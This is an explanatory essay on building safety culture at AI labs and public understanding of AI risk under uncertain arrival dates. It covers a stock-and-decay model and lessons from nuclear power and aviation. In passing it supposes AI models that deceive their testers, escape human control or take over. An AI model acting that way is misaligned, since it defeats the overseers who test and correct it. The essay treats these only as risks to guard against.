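# Safety culture in AI labs and public understanding of AI risk: how they build up, fade and survive missed forecasts

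## Why slowly built safeguards appeal when the arrival date is unknown

Safety culture means the shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with speed or profit. Nuclear regulators have long used the term. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to AI labs, also called frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them also put hope in public awareness of the danger and in professional norms, the practices that people in a field expect of one another whoever employs them.

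These safeguards all take years to build. Their supporters still think the time is well spent because the arrival date is so uncertain.

### An unknown date

The arrival date is the date when AI becomes capable enough to transform society or cause a catastrophe. Forecasts of it differ by decades.

At the early end of the forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without it. The group behind the forecast, the AI Futures Project, also sees a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's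 board, holds a similar view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance, absent a slowdown, of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

The experts surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect a much longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

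Some of this gap comes from different definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while the superhuman AI researcher has to master only one occupation. But people who forecast the same event also disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI is more likely than not to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the probability at around 20%.

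They disagree about the effect of a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research produces better AI, which then does the research even better with roughly the same pool of chips. Kokotajlo expects this loop to speed up progress a great deal, but Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to put much credence in that.

The evidence is also hard to interpret. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts mainly because of that report. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but came to think that people were reading too much into them. Part of the speed-up may come from extra computing power for experiments. Anthropic staff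 had reported in informal polls that AI made their work as much as 12 times faster, but Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for frontier AI, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even an AI that does AI research quickly may need data from outside that field before it can beat experts at everything else.

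Forecasts also change quickly. Less than three months before the November update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 and less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group later inferred from METR's report. Forecasts also miss in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions) had mostly underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

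A careful person can't rule out arrival next year or in the second half of the century. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away, and doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before the arrival itself.

### Work that suits one date and not another

Not knowing the arrival date matters more because work that helps for one date often doesn't help for another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares three cases, in which AI completely takes over AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

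In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops the technology first, in a world much like the present one, with no binding international agreements on it. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable in this case. Extra money helps less than one might expect, because nobody can start projects and train researchers fast enough to spend it well. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and China may be ahead. In the note, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead by 2045.

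Work that pays off slowly is more valuable if AI arrives later. Outreach to high-school and college students does far more good if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives in 2027, when many of them will still be studying. The same goes for backing a candidate for state office who might reach a more influential post years later. Building up AI safety research in China also looks more worthwhile with a later arrival, because it takes a long time and China's attitude is more likely to matter by then.

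Anyone with a limited budget therefore has to bet on when AI will arrive. An emergency plan funded today may be outdated in 15 years because the companies it covers no longer lead, while students funded today may not be ready if AI arrives soon. Funders can spread their money over several possible dates or look for work that helps on most of them. Forethought thinks a good deal of work does, at least in part. For example, a research community that forms to prepare for an early arrival can turn to other problems if AI comes late.

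### The claim and its four parts

Slowly built safeguards, such as safety culture, professional norms and public awareness, seem well suited to an unknown arrival date. The argument is that they grow a little each year and are useful whenever AI arrives, so nobody has to guess the year correctly. Society would have a small amount of each to draw on if AI arrived in 2028, and a large amount if it arrived in 2045.

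Ord makes a version of this case for a possible research norm in his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Today's AI models write out their reasoning in human language that researchers can read. Developers already seem reluctant to train models in ways that would make this reasoning illegible. Ord thinks this reluctance may be the beginning of a norm, and that such a norm becomes harder to violate the longer it survives.

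The comparison with savings is attractive, but it contains four assumptions, and each of them could be wrong by itself:

- These things accumulate. A year of effort adds to what earlier years left behind.
- They last. Most of what has built up is still there after a few years in which nobody renews it.
- They survive a milestone slip, which is a predicted AI capability or event failing to arrive by the date given for it.
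- They change decisions. When the dangerous moment comes, a company or a government acts differently because of them.

Trust, habit and awareness can each be treated as a stock, a quantity that effort adds to and decay takes from. Whether a stock accumulates depends partly on speed. Any effort has a build-up time, the delay before it has its first effect, and an effort with a build-up time of three years contributes nothing if the arrival date is 2027. A safeguard meant to help whenever the date falls has to help if the date is early as well as if it is late.

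Safety culture and public understanding fade through neglect, as when experienced staff leave, newcomers never learn why a rule exists, or newspapers turn to other subjects. A missed forecast can damage them suddenly, even if people have maintained them well, so durability alone doesn't protect them. Suppose a campaign has spent five years persuading voters that AI will be dangerous by 2030. If 2030 passes quietly, voters' memory of that message becomes a problem for the campaign.

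The last assumption is that the stock will have an effect. A stock can grow for 20 years, lose nothing and survive several failed forecasts without having one. Staff at a developer might care about safety, say so in every survey, and still release the model on schedule. Voters might stay worried for a generation and never choose a candidate because of it. This assumption is also the hardest to test, because the most important decisions have not been made yet. Evidence has to come from smaller decisions that companies and governments have already made, and from other dangerous technologies.

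### Culture and norms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines safety culture, for the industry the commission oversees, as the core values and behaviours that come from a collective commitment by leaders and individuals "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The competing goals are important because an organisation that takes care when safety conflicts with none of its other goals has shown very little about its culture.

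Suppose that two days before a launch, an engineer at a frontier developer finds a test result that nobody can explain and halts the release. A written rule may have granted the authority to do so, but culture determines whether the engineer dares to use it, whether managers back the decision while a competitor launches first, and how colleagues treat the engineer the following month. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also distinguishes having rules and procedures from having members who internalise them, and describes a strong safety culture as one whose members see safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work.

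*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, calls culture "a permitting frame", meaning that it makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, or for someone to refuse to proceed. This limits culture as a safeguard, because a person still has to override or refuse. For that reason, the paper warns against treating culture as a component that managers can install.

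A professional norm applies beyond one employer. Suppose AI researchers everywhere expect developers to publish safety test results when they release a model, even if no law requires it. A company that publishes nothing will hear complaints from its own staff, researchers elsewhere and people it hopes to hire, and researchers who change jobs will take the expectation with them. Many developers do share the practice of publishing a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI and G42.

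A company can follow a safety norm without having a safety culture. It may publish test results because everyone does, then overrule the engineer who finds them alarming. A company can also be cautious in a field that doesn't expect it to be. The difference matters especially if advanced AI arrives late. If newcomers overtake today's leading developers by 2035, as Forethought thinks possible, a good culture inside one of the old leaders may protect nobody, but a norm could spread to the new leaders through the people they hire.

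### Concern, salience and understanding

"Public awareness" is a looser term, and it covers at least three things.

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when surveyed. A voter who tells a phone interviewer that they are very worried about the dangers of AI may not have thought about AI that week until the interviewer raised it, and may later choose a candidate because of rents.

Salience is how readily people think of AI risk unprompted and let it affect their votes or actions. For example, a voter might bring up AI when a candidate at the door asks what matters most this year. A survey can gauge salience with an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is. People can easily be very concerned about AI risk without it being salient, because they can sincerely worry about dozens of things and an election forces them to choose among them.

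The public salience of AI is also hard to measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project counted its prediction about salience as its biggest predictive error, because the survey it had chosen showed no progress. Yet AI seemed much more salient to the forecasters than it had a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

Concern and salience don't imply understanding, which means knowing what the danger is, how it could come about and what might reduce it. Three voters might all tell a pollster that AI worries them a great deal, while one is thinking of a job, another of faked videos and the third of AI systems that escape human control. They would want different laws, and a politician who sees only the total cannot tell which. Awareness can also spread through inaccurate reports. According to Ord, many media outlets reported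 *AI 2027*, a scenario meant as an illustration, as a sharp prediction, so a large audience heard the year but not how uncertain it was.

Patel put the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" above the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil. A public that is worried but doesn't understand the stakes might well support campaigners' calls for a pause in AI development. It would have more trouble judging whether the pause had achieved anything, or when it would be safe to end it.

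## A simple model of build-up and decay

When Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014, the median estimate in a recent survey of 174 experts was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With decades apparently left, he asked which work on threats to humanity's survival should come early and which could wait. His answer includes most of the case for building things slowly, but also a condition that safety culture and public awareness may not meet.

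### What should come early

Ord's reason for waiting is that we are nearsighted about future dangers. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone could spend ten years on one way of making AI safe, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

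Other considerations favour an early start. Course setting, or correcting a wrong direction, saves more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better-run organisations and political influence, which people can use for longer if they get them early. Growth means effort that produces more effort, as when recruits to a movement find further recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growth would flatten out once the people who are easiest to reach had joined. The last consideration, serial depth, applies to work whose stages have to be done in order. Ord was least sure of this one, since examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

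Safety culture and public understanding seem worth building early. Both are general-purpose resources that people can apply to whatever danger emerges, so they remain useful even if no one can yet foresee its details. An engineer who feels free to halt a launch is useful whether the new model can attack power grids or deceive its testers. Some of the work must also happen in sequence, since staff may need to see managers back one such engineer before a second will take the risk.

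Ord counted influence as self-improvement only where the gain lasts and takes little to maintain. But *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which models how fast funders should spend their money, uses a guess that influence over AI development loses half its value in about 2.8 years. The companies that listen today may fall behind, and each new competitor makes them a smaller part of the field. If that guess is roughly right, influence is a poor fit for Ord's category.

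In *Broad Timelines*, written twelve years after the first essay, Ord estimates how much the chance that transformative AI arrives early should count against a slow project. A book takes about five years from first plan to impact. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI comes within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. If someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an impact, he guesses that it stays the best about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives first. He also gives examples of slow work that succeeded, such as AI governance, an idea he didn't understand when he first heard of it ten years ago and now a field with hundreds of practitioners. A founder of successful projects will naturally think of successes, so these examples show that slow work can succeed but not how often it does.

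The 80% also covers only the risk of finishing the book too late, not the risk that readers forget it. If the book's influence began in 2031 and halved every two years, about 9% would be left in 2038, Ord's median date. If it halved every ten years, 62% would be left.

### The formula

Let S be the size of a stock, such as the trust that lets staff at an AI developer report bad news. Effort adds *a* units to it each year, and whatever exists decays at a yearly rate *d*. The stock then changes at the rate

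dS/dt = a − dS

where the *d* on the right is the decay rate. Starting from nothing, the stock after t years is

S(t) = (a/d)(1 − e^(−dt))

At first there is little to decay, so nearly all the effort adds to the stock. The yearly loss grows with the stock until it equals the yearly effort, and the stock then levels off at *a*/*d*. The half-life is ln(2)/*d*, or about 0.69/*d*. If an effort has a build-up time, the whole curve starts that much later.

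To hold a stock steady, each year's effort must replace that year's loss, which is about 35% of the stock with a two-year half-life and about 7% with a ten-year half-life. A company whose staff lose trust at the faster rate has to rebuild about a third of that trust every year to keep it at the same level.

The comparison with savings misleads here because the stock decays, so each year of steady effort adds less than the last. Suppose a funder pays for one unit of effort every year. With a two-year half-life, the stock reaches 0.85 units after one year, 1.9 after three and 2.8 after ten, so the last seven years add less than one unit. With a ten-year half-life, it reaches 0.97 units after one year, 2.7 after three and 7.2 after ten, and it can eventually approach 14.4. The two stocks are almost the same size after one year, but the more durable one is over twice as large after ten. Durability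 therefore matters much more if AI arrives in 2036 than if it arrives next year.

Cook and Corlouer use equations of the same form for two stocks, research and influence. In their model, research decays at about 3% a year, a half-life of 23 years. These figures are rough guesses by Cook, who spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The 90% range for the half-life of influence runs from about three months to nearly five years. Only measurement can settle how fast safety habits and campaign messages fade.

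### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI arrives in 1, 3 or 10 years, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A funder puts in one unit of effort today and wants as much of it as possible to be working when AI arrives.

| Effort made today | Left if AI arrives in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, two-year half-life | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
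| Takes two years to act, ten-year half-life | 0 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Takes two years to act, two-year half-life | 0 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Acts at once, ten-year half-life | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The slow, durable effort needs two years to act, and its effect then halves every ten years. If AI arrives in year three, the effect has been fading for one year and 93% of it is left. If AI arrives in year ten, it has been fading for eight years and 57% is left. The average is 0.4 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.57, or 0.60. That is twice the average for an effort that acts at once and halves every two years, even though the slow effort has no effect if AI arrives in one year.

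The slow effort with a two-year half-life does about as well as the quick one. Because of its delay, it has no effect in year one, but less of its effect has faded by year three. With these dates, the two differences happen to cancel.

The ranking depends on how likely the earliest date is. If the other two dates stay equally likely, the quick, short-lived effort ranks above the slow, durable one once the chance of arrival in one year exceeds about 44%. Few forecasters put the chance that high, but a funder who does should fund quick efforts.

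Suppose a well-publicised forecast fails in year two and destroys 30% of the slow, durable stock. The stock's average value falls from 0.60 to 0.42, because all of its value comes from cases where arrival happens after the failure. The same failure would reduce the value of the quick, short-lived effort by only about 16%, because nearly half of that value comes from cases where arrival happens in year one.

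An asset is worthwhile at every date only if its build-up time is short and its half-life is long, as in the last row of the table. Such assets are hard to find. A developer might come close by hiring people who learned careful habits elsewhere, because a former employer has already put in the build-up time.

### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats half a stock as half as useful as a whole one, but norms may not work that way. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players could see only their own and their partner's choices and got no reward for agreeing as a group, yet every group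 quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name, and varied the confederates' share of the group.

In five groups the confederates made up 21% or less, and all five groups kept the old name. Some ordinary players tried the new name but went back, and by the last round only 6% of ordinary players on average were using it. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31%, and most of the ordinary players switched. In one matched pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

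Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which players choose whatever name would have worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. Above the critical share, enough players see the new name often enough to switch, and each switch makes the next one more likely.

If safety norms behave like this, a campaign that wins over a fifth of a company's engineers and then runs out of money may leave nothing behind. Decay makes the problem worse. Suppose a norm takes hold only when the stock reaches 3 units, and a funder supplies one unit a year. With a ten-year half-life, the stock reaches 3 units in about three and a half years. With a two-year half-life, it levels off at 2.9 and never reaches the threshold, even if AI arrives late. But once a norm has taken hold, it may need much less upkeep, because everyone then does better by following it.

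The experiment was very different from an AI company. Nobody cared which name won, all players had equal power, and the confederates never wavered. In a company, an engineer who delays a launch costs the company money, and a chief executive has more influence than other employees. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and earlier theories and observations had put the critical share anywhere from 10 to 40%. The experiment suggests that a threshold can exist, and that progress just below it may have very little effect.

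Thresholds also change how a funder should spend. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat when society is badly prepared, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. A rich funder should spend quickly to reach the steep part, while a poor one should often save until it can, so neither strategy involves adding a little every year.

A stock can also grow every year and still fall behind the level needed for safety. More capable AI can do more harm, and releasing it is probably more profitable, so a culture strong enough to delay a chatbot may be too weak to delay a system that could replace most office workers. If the level needed grows exponentially, constant effort cannot keep up with it. Suppose the durable stock gets one unit of effort a year, and the level needed starts at 0.5 units and doubles every two years. After three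 years the stock is 2.7 units and the level needed is 1.4. After ten years the stock is 7.2 units and the level needed is 16.

The price of each unit may also rise. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence over AI development in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy 2% as much, because more groups compete for the same attention and more companies could build AGI. Forethought also expects people in AI safety to lose influence over time, especially if a government or China takes the lead. But it thinks that if AI arrives later, governments and philanthropists will put more resources into preventing an AI takeover, and the risk of a takeover will probably be lower. In that case, less might depend on any one group's stock.

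The last complication, a more hopeful one, is that some stocks add to their own growth, as when people with good habits teach them to newcomers. If each unit of stock produces *g* new units a year, the equation becomes dS/dt = a + gS − dS. When *g* is larger than *d*, the stock keeps growing until there is no one left to reach. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, a stock grows by a factor of 2.6 to 9.3 in ten years. A slip that destroyed 30% of it would take roughly 1.6 to 3.7 years to make up, provided people kept joining at the old rate.

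The rates of build-up and decay might not stay constant as a group or norm gains or loses support. If newcomers copy what they see around them, a norm that loses followers also has fewer people to pass it on. Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast can change its core values or become more likely to collapse. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a group's influence makes its further spending 1.23 times as productive, because a trusted group gets opportunities that others don't. Their range of uncertainty also includes a fall in productivity, since people may come to distrust a group that is amassing power.

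### If AI is only a few years away

Some people who plan for AI's arrival think assets that take a long time to build are a poor investment. Multiplier's newsletter post *Timelines to what?* (2026) argues this using the example of a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes its holder 40% more effective afterwards. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the degree makes no difference to the total work done, because five years at 1.4 times the original effectiveness equal seven years without the degree. If the arrival date is uncertain, getting the degree is barely better than skipping it.

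The post then accounts for when the most important decisions about AI will be made, using rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later, which makes the degree look even better. But Multiplier also thinks one person's work matters more if AI comes early, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to tell which companies and techniques will be involved. The post therefore triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The years before 2029 then have 44% of the total weight and those after 2036 have 13%, and the degree becomes the worse choice.

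The same multipliers change the worked example. If arrival in one year counts three times as much as arrival in three or ten years, the slow, durable effort scores 0.43 and the quick, short-lived one 0.41. If the ten-year arrival falls just after 2036 and counts for a third, the quick effort scores 0.50 and the slow one 0.40. A milestone slip in year two would put the slow effort behind in both cases. So the objection is strong enough to reverse the result, although the reversal depends mostly on the multipliers. Multiplier took them from answers to a slightly different survey question and says they may be totally wrong.

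Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, also leans towards early dates and suggests planning for a date by which AI has only a 30% chance of arriving, partly because it is easier to switch from plans for an early arrival to plans for a late one than the reverse. But Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years of continuous effort and can't be rushed at the end.

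That exception covers much of what people hope to gain from public understanding and professional norms. Forethought makes a similar reply to the objection, arguing that people cannot always postpone slow work without loss. Forecasts can also change faster than slow work can respond. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* originally forecast AGI around 2027, moved its median to the end of 2029 in February 2026, and by November had moved it back to around the end of 2027. A funder who followed these forecasts, starting a three-year programme in February and dropping it in November, would have paid for nine months of work and received nothing.

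Researchers have a further reply that doesn't carry over to culture. In *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful, because people can hand it to capable AI systems to continue. Half-finished trust between engineers and their managers is much harder to hand over than a written agenda.

Some work on culture may also take effect sooner than people assume. Delaney thinks internal policy and governance work at AI developers can matter even if AI arrives very soon. In *AGI timelines in governance*, Campos (2022) was similarly 85% confident that promoting a security mindset inside AI companies was comparatively more promising if AGI came before 2030, and 90% confident that general community building was more promising if it came later. Within months, a few managers can change how one company handles a worrying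 test result, while educating voters or a whole profession takes longer.

Different people can therefore reasonably plan for different arrival dates. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who could immediately help reduce the risk of an AI takeover should probably focus on early arrival, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. Delaney thinks staff at frontier developers should plan for very early dates and high-school students for later ones.

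The objection applies to new efforts, but some of the stock already exists. If a developer's staff are used to reporting problems, that habit would help even if AI arrived within nine months, a possibility Ord told Wiblin he could not rule out. Without upkeep, the habit would lose about 7% of its strength in a year if its half-life were ten years, and 29% if it were two. Anyone who expects AI soon therefore has good reason to maintain such habits before starting anything that takes years to work.

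## How safety culture is built and measured in dangerous industries

The worked example used invented half-lives and build-up times. The nuclear power and aviation industries have worked on safety culture for decades, and their histories give a rough idea of how long it takes to build. It is harder to establish how many accidents safety culture prevents.

### Where the term came from

In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) found no use of "safety culture" in the press or academic journals before 1980. One early use came after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, when a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers suggested that other countries didn't necessarily share the American sense of safety. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident.

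The nuclear industry gave the term "safety culture" its current meaning. After a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the term in their report on the accident. Others took it up without agreeing on what it meant, so the advisers defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives nuclear safety the attention it deserves as "an overriding priority".

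The advisers had first stressed the operators' mistakes. After new evidence emerged, the IAEA put more weight on the faulty design of the reactor's control rods and safety systems, and it also described failures of regulation and management throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Good habits in a control room can't make up for a dangerous design, so designers and regulators need a safety culture too. At an AI lab, the researchers who train a model would need one as well as the team that tests it before release.

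People still disagree about what "safety culture" means. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, lists several definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and states that none is universal.

### How rules become habits

The IAEA divides safety culture into a framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it. The framework begins with hiring. The agency expects nuclear operators to consider attitudes to safety when hiring and promoting staff, because a careless person with good technical skills may rise to a post where carelessness is dangerous.

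The IAEA says that incentives at a nuclear power plant should not depend on output alone. If an AI lab paid bonuses for launching on time but not for finding flaws, its staff would soon learn that launching on time mattered more, regardless of the company's safety policy.

Some industries also let any employee stop work that seems unsafe. That authority has little effect if managers overrule the people who use it. *Unsafe at any AUC* suggests that an organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. Otherwise staff have to win the same argument each time they raise a concern, often just before a deadline.

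People must also be willing to report mistakes, including their own. Punishing every mistake would teach staff to hide them. The IAEA advises managers to treat errors mainly as a source of experience and to reserve discipline for gross negligence and repeated failures.

Nuclear workers build safety habits through routine. Before a task, they ask themselves what could go wrong and what they would do about it. Control room staff retrain on simulators, and maintenance crews rehearse complex jobs on mock-ups. The IAEA expects that, with enough practice, workers will ask these questions largely automatically on familiar tasks. It also warns that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

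James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, described the result in 1997 as an informed culture, in which the people running a system know where its dangers are. It has four components:

- In a reporting culture, people admit errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, they know which actions will get them punished and trust that honest mistakes won't.
- In a flexible culture, decisions pass in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.
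- In a learning culture, the organisation changes what it does in response to what it hears.

The components depend on each other. Staff won't report if they expect unfair punishment, and they will eventually stop reporting if they see that nothing changes.

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle bad news, from "pathological" through "bureaucratic" to "generative". Patrick Hudson and colleagues later turned this into a five-step ladder for the oil industry. Suppose a tester at an AI lab finds that a new model can help someone attack a power grid. In a pathological company, managers tell the tester to keep quiet. A reactive company takes the subject seriously only after an attack. A calculative one records the result on the right form, sees that it falls just under the official threshold and carries on. A proactive company looks for related weaknesses before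 anyone exploits them. In a generative company, engineers outside the safety team also look for such problems, and managers worry when they haven't heard any bad news for a while.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Zack Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, the presidential commission that investigated concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to guarantee safety, and that the industry also had to set and enforce its own standards. That same year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Pate later led.

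INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes its peer reviews. INPO and the utilities jointly write standards that often exceed the legal requirements. A team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and gives the plant an overall score. INPO discusses the findings with the utility's chief executive, keeps them confidential and checks that the plant fixes its problems. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, who could take what they learned back to their own plants.

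INPO can pressure poor performers in several ways. In a closed session at a yearly conference, it shows the chief executives a ranking of all plants, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The industry's insurer also sees the reviews. INPO can suspend a member, which would make it harder for that utility to get insurance, though by 2007 it had never needed to.

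The utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw the same incentive in oil drilling, where the industry's reputation also depends on its worst performers. But the commission thought the model would be hard to copy, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. One difference was that only 26 utilities owned all US nuclear power reactors.

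In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates among staff had fallen by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures. Regulation, equipment and the financial reward for running plants steadily may also have changed over the same period. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model INPO's contribution and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to it.

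Progress was slow and uneven. In March 1987, eight years after Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that operators at the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it gave the owner 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running there, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Pate told the owner's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by TMIA, a campaign group. But it was the regulator that closed the plant, not peer pressure. The shutdown had cost the owner about $250 million by the time the NRC allowed a restart in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

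The industry didn't write down its principles of safety culture until 2004, 25 years after it founded INPO and two years after corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio exposed further lapses. By 2026 every American utility with a nuclear plant was a member, but 47 years of shared habits did not automatically extend to new companies, some of them from Silicon Valley, that had never run a reactor. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others thought it was too early to commit.

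### Aviation's reports and crew training

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes names before it shares its findings. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. This administrative rule applies Reason's idea of a just culture, and the industry had it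 working within about a year and a half of the crash.

Teaching crews to speak up took much longer. In December 1978 a United airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The crew knew the fuel was low but didn't get the captain to act in time. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began training crews in 1981 to share information and challenge one another. The method, now called crew resource management, spread to other airlines. The FAA required it for pilots at major American airlines from 1998, almost 20 years after the workshop.

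In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, at least in simulators. The reviewers could not tell whether it had reduced accidents, partly because airline crashes are so rare that even a large improvement is hard to detect. AI labs would have the same difficulty showing that a training course had made a catastrophe less likely.

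### What safety climate surveys can show

The IAEA's advisers expected everyone in the industry to respond to their description of a good safety culture with "But this is what we do already". Staff surveys can partly check that claim. The usual measure of safety culture is safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organisation takes safety.

In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published an early safety survey of 20 Israeli factories. He asked 20 workers at each factory how management treated safety and whether careful workers got promoted, among other questions, and the scores broadly matched the judgement of safety inspectors. Modern surveys work in much the same way. Employees rate their agreement with statements such as "my manager would delay a job to fix a hazard". Researchers average the answers for each team or company and check whether colleagues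 agree, because if half of a team strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees, the average doesn't reflect anyone's experience.

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared these scores with accidents. Sharon Clarke's 2006 analysis of 32 studies found a correlation of about −0.22, where 0 means no link and −1 means that a better climate always goes with fewer accidents. Differences in climate therefore accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in accidents. Climate was more closely related to whether workers followed safety rules (0.43) and volunteered for safety activities (0.50), but workers usually reported that behaviour themselves, and someone who wants to please the employer may give flattering answers about both the climate and their own behaviour.

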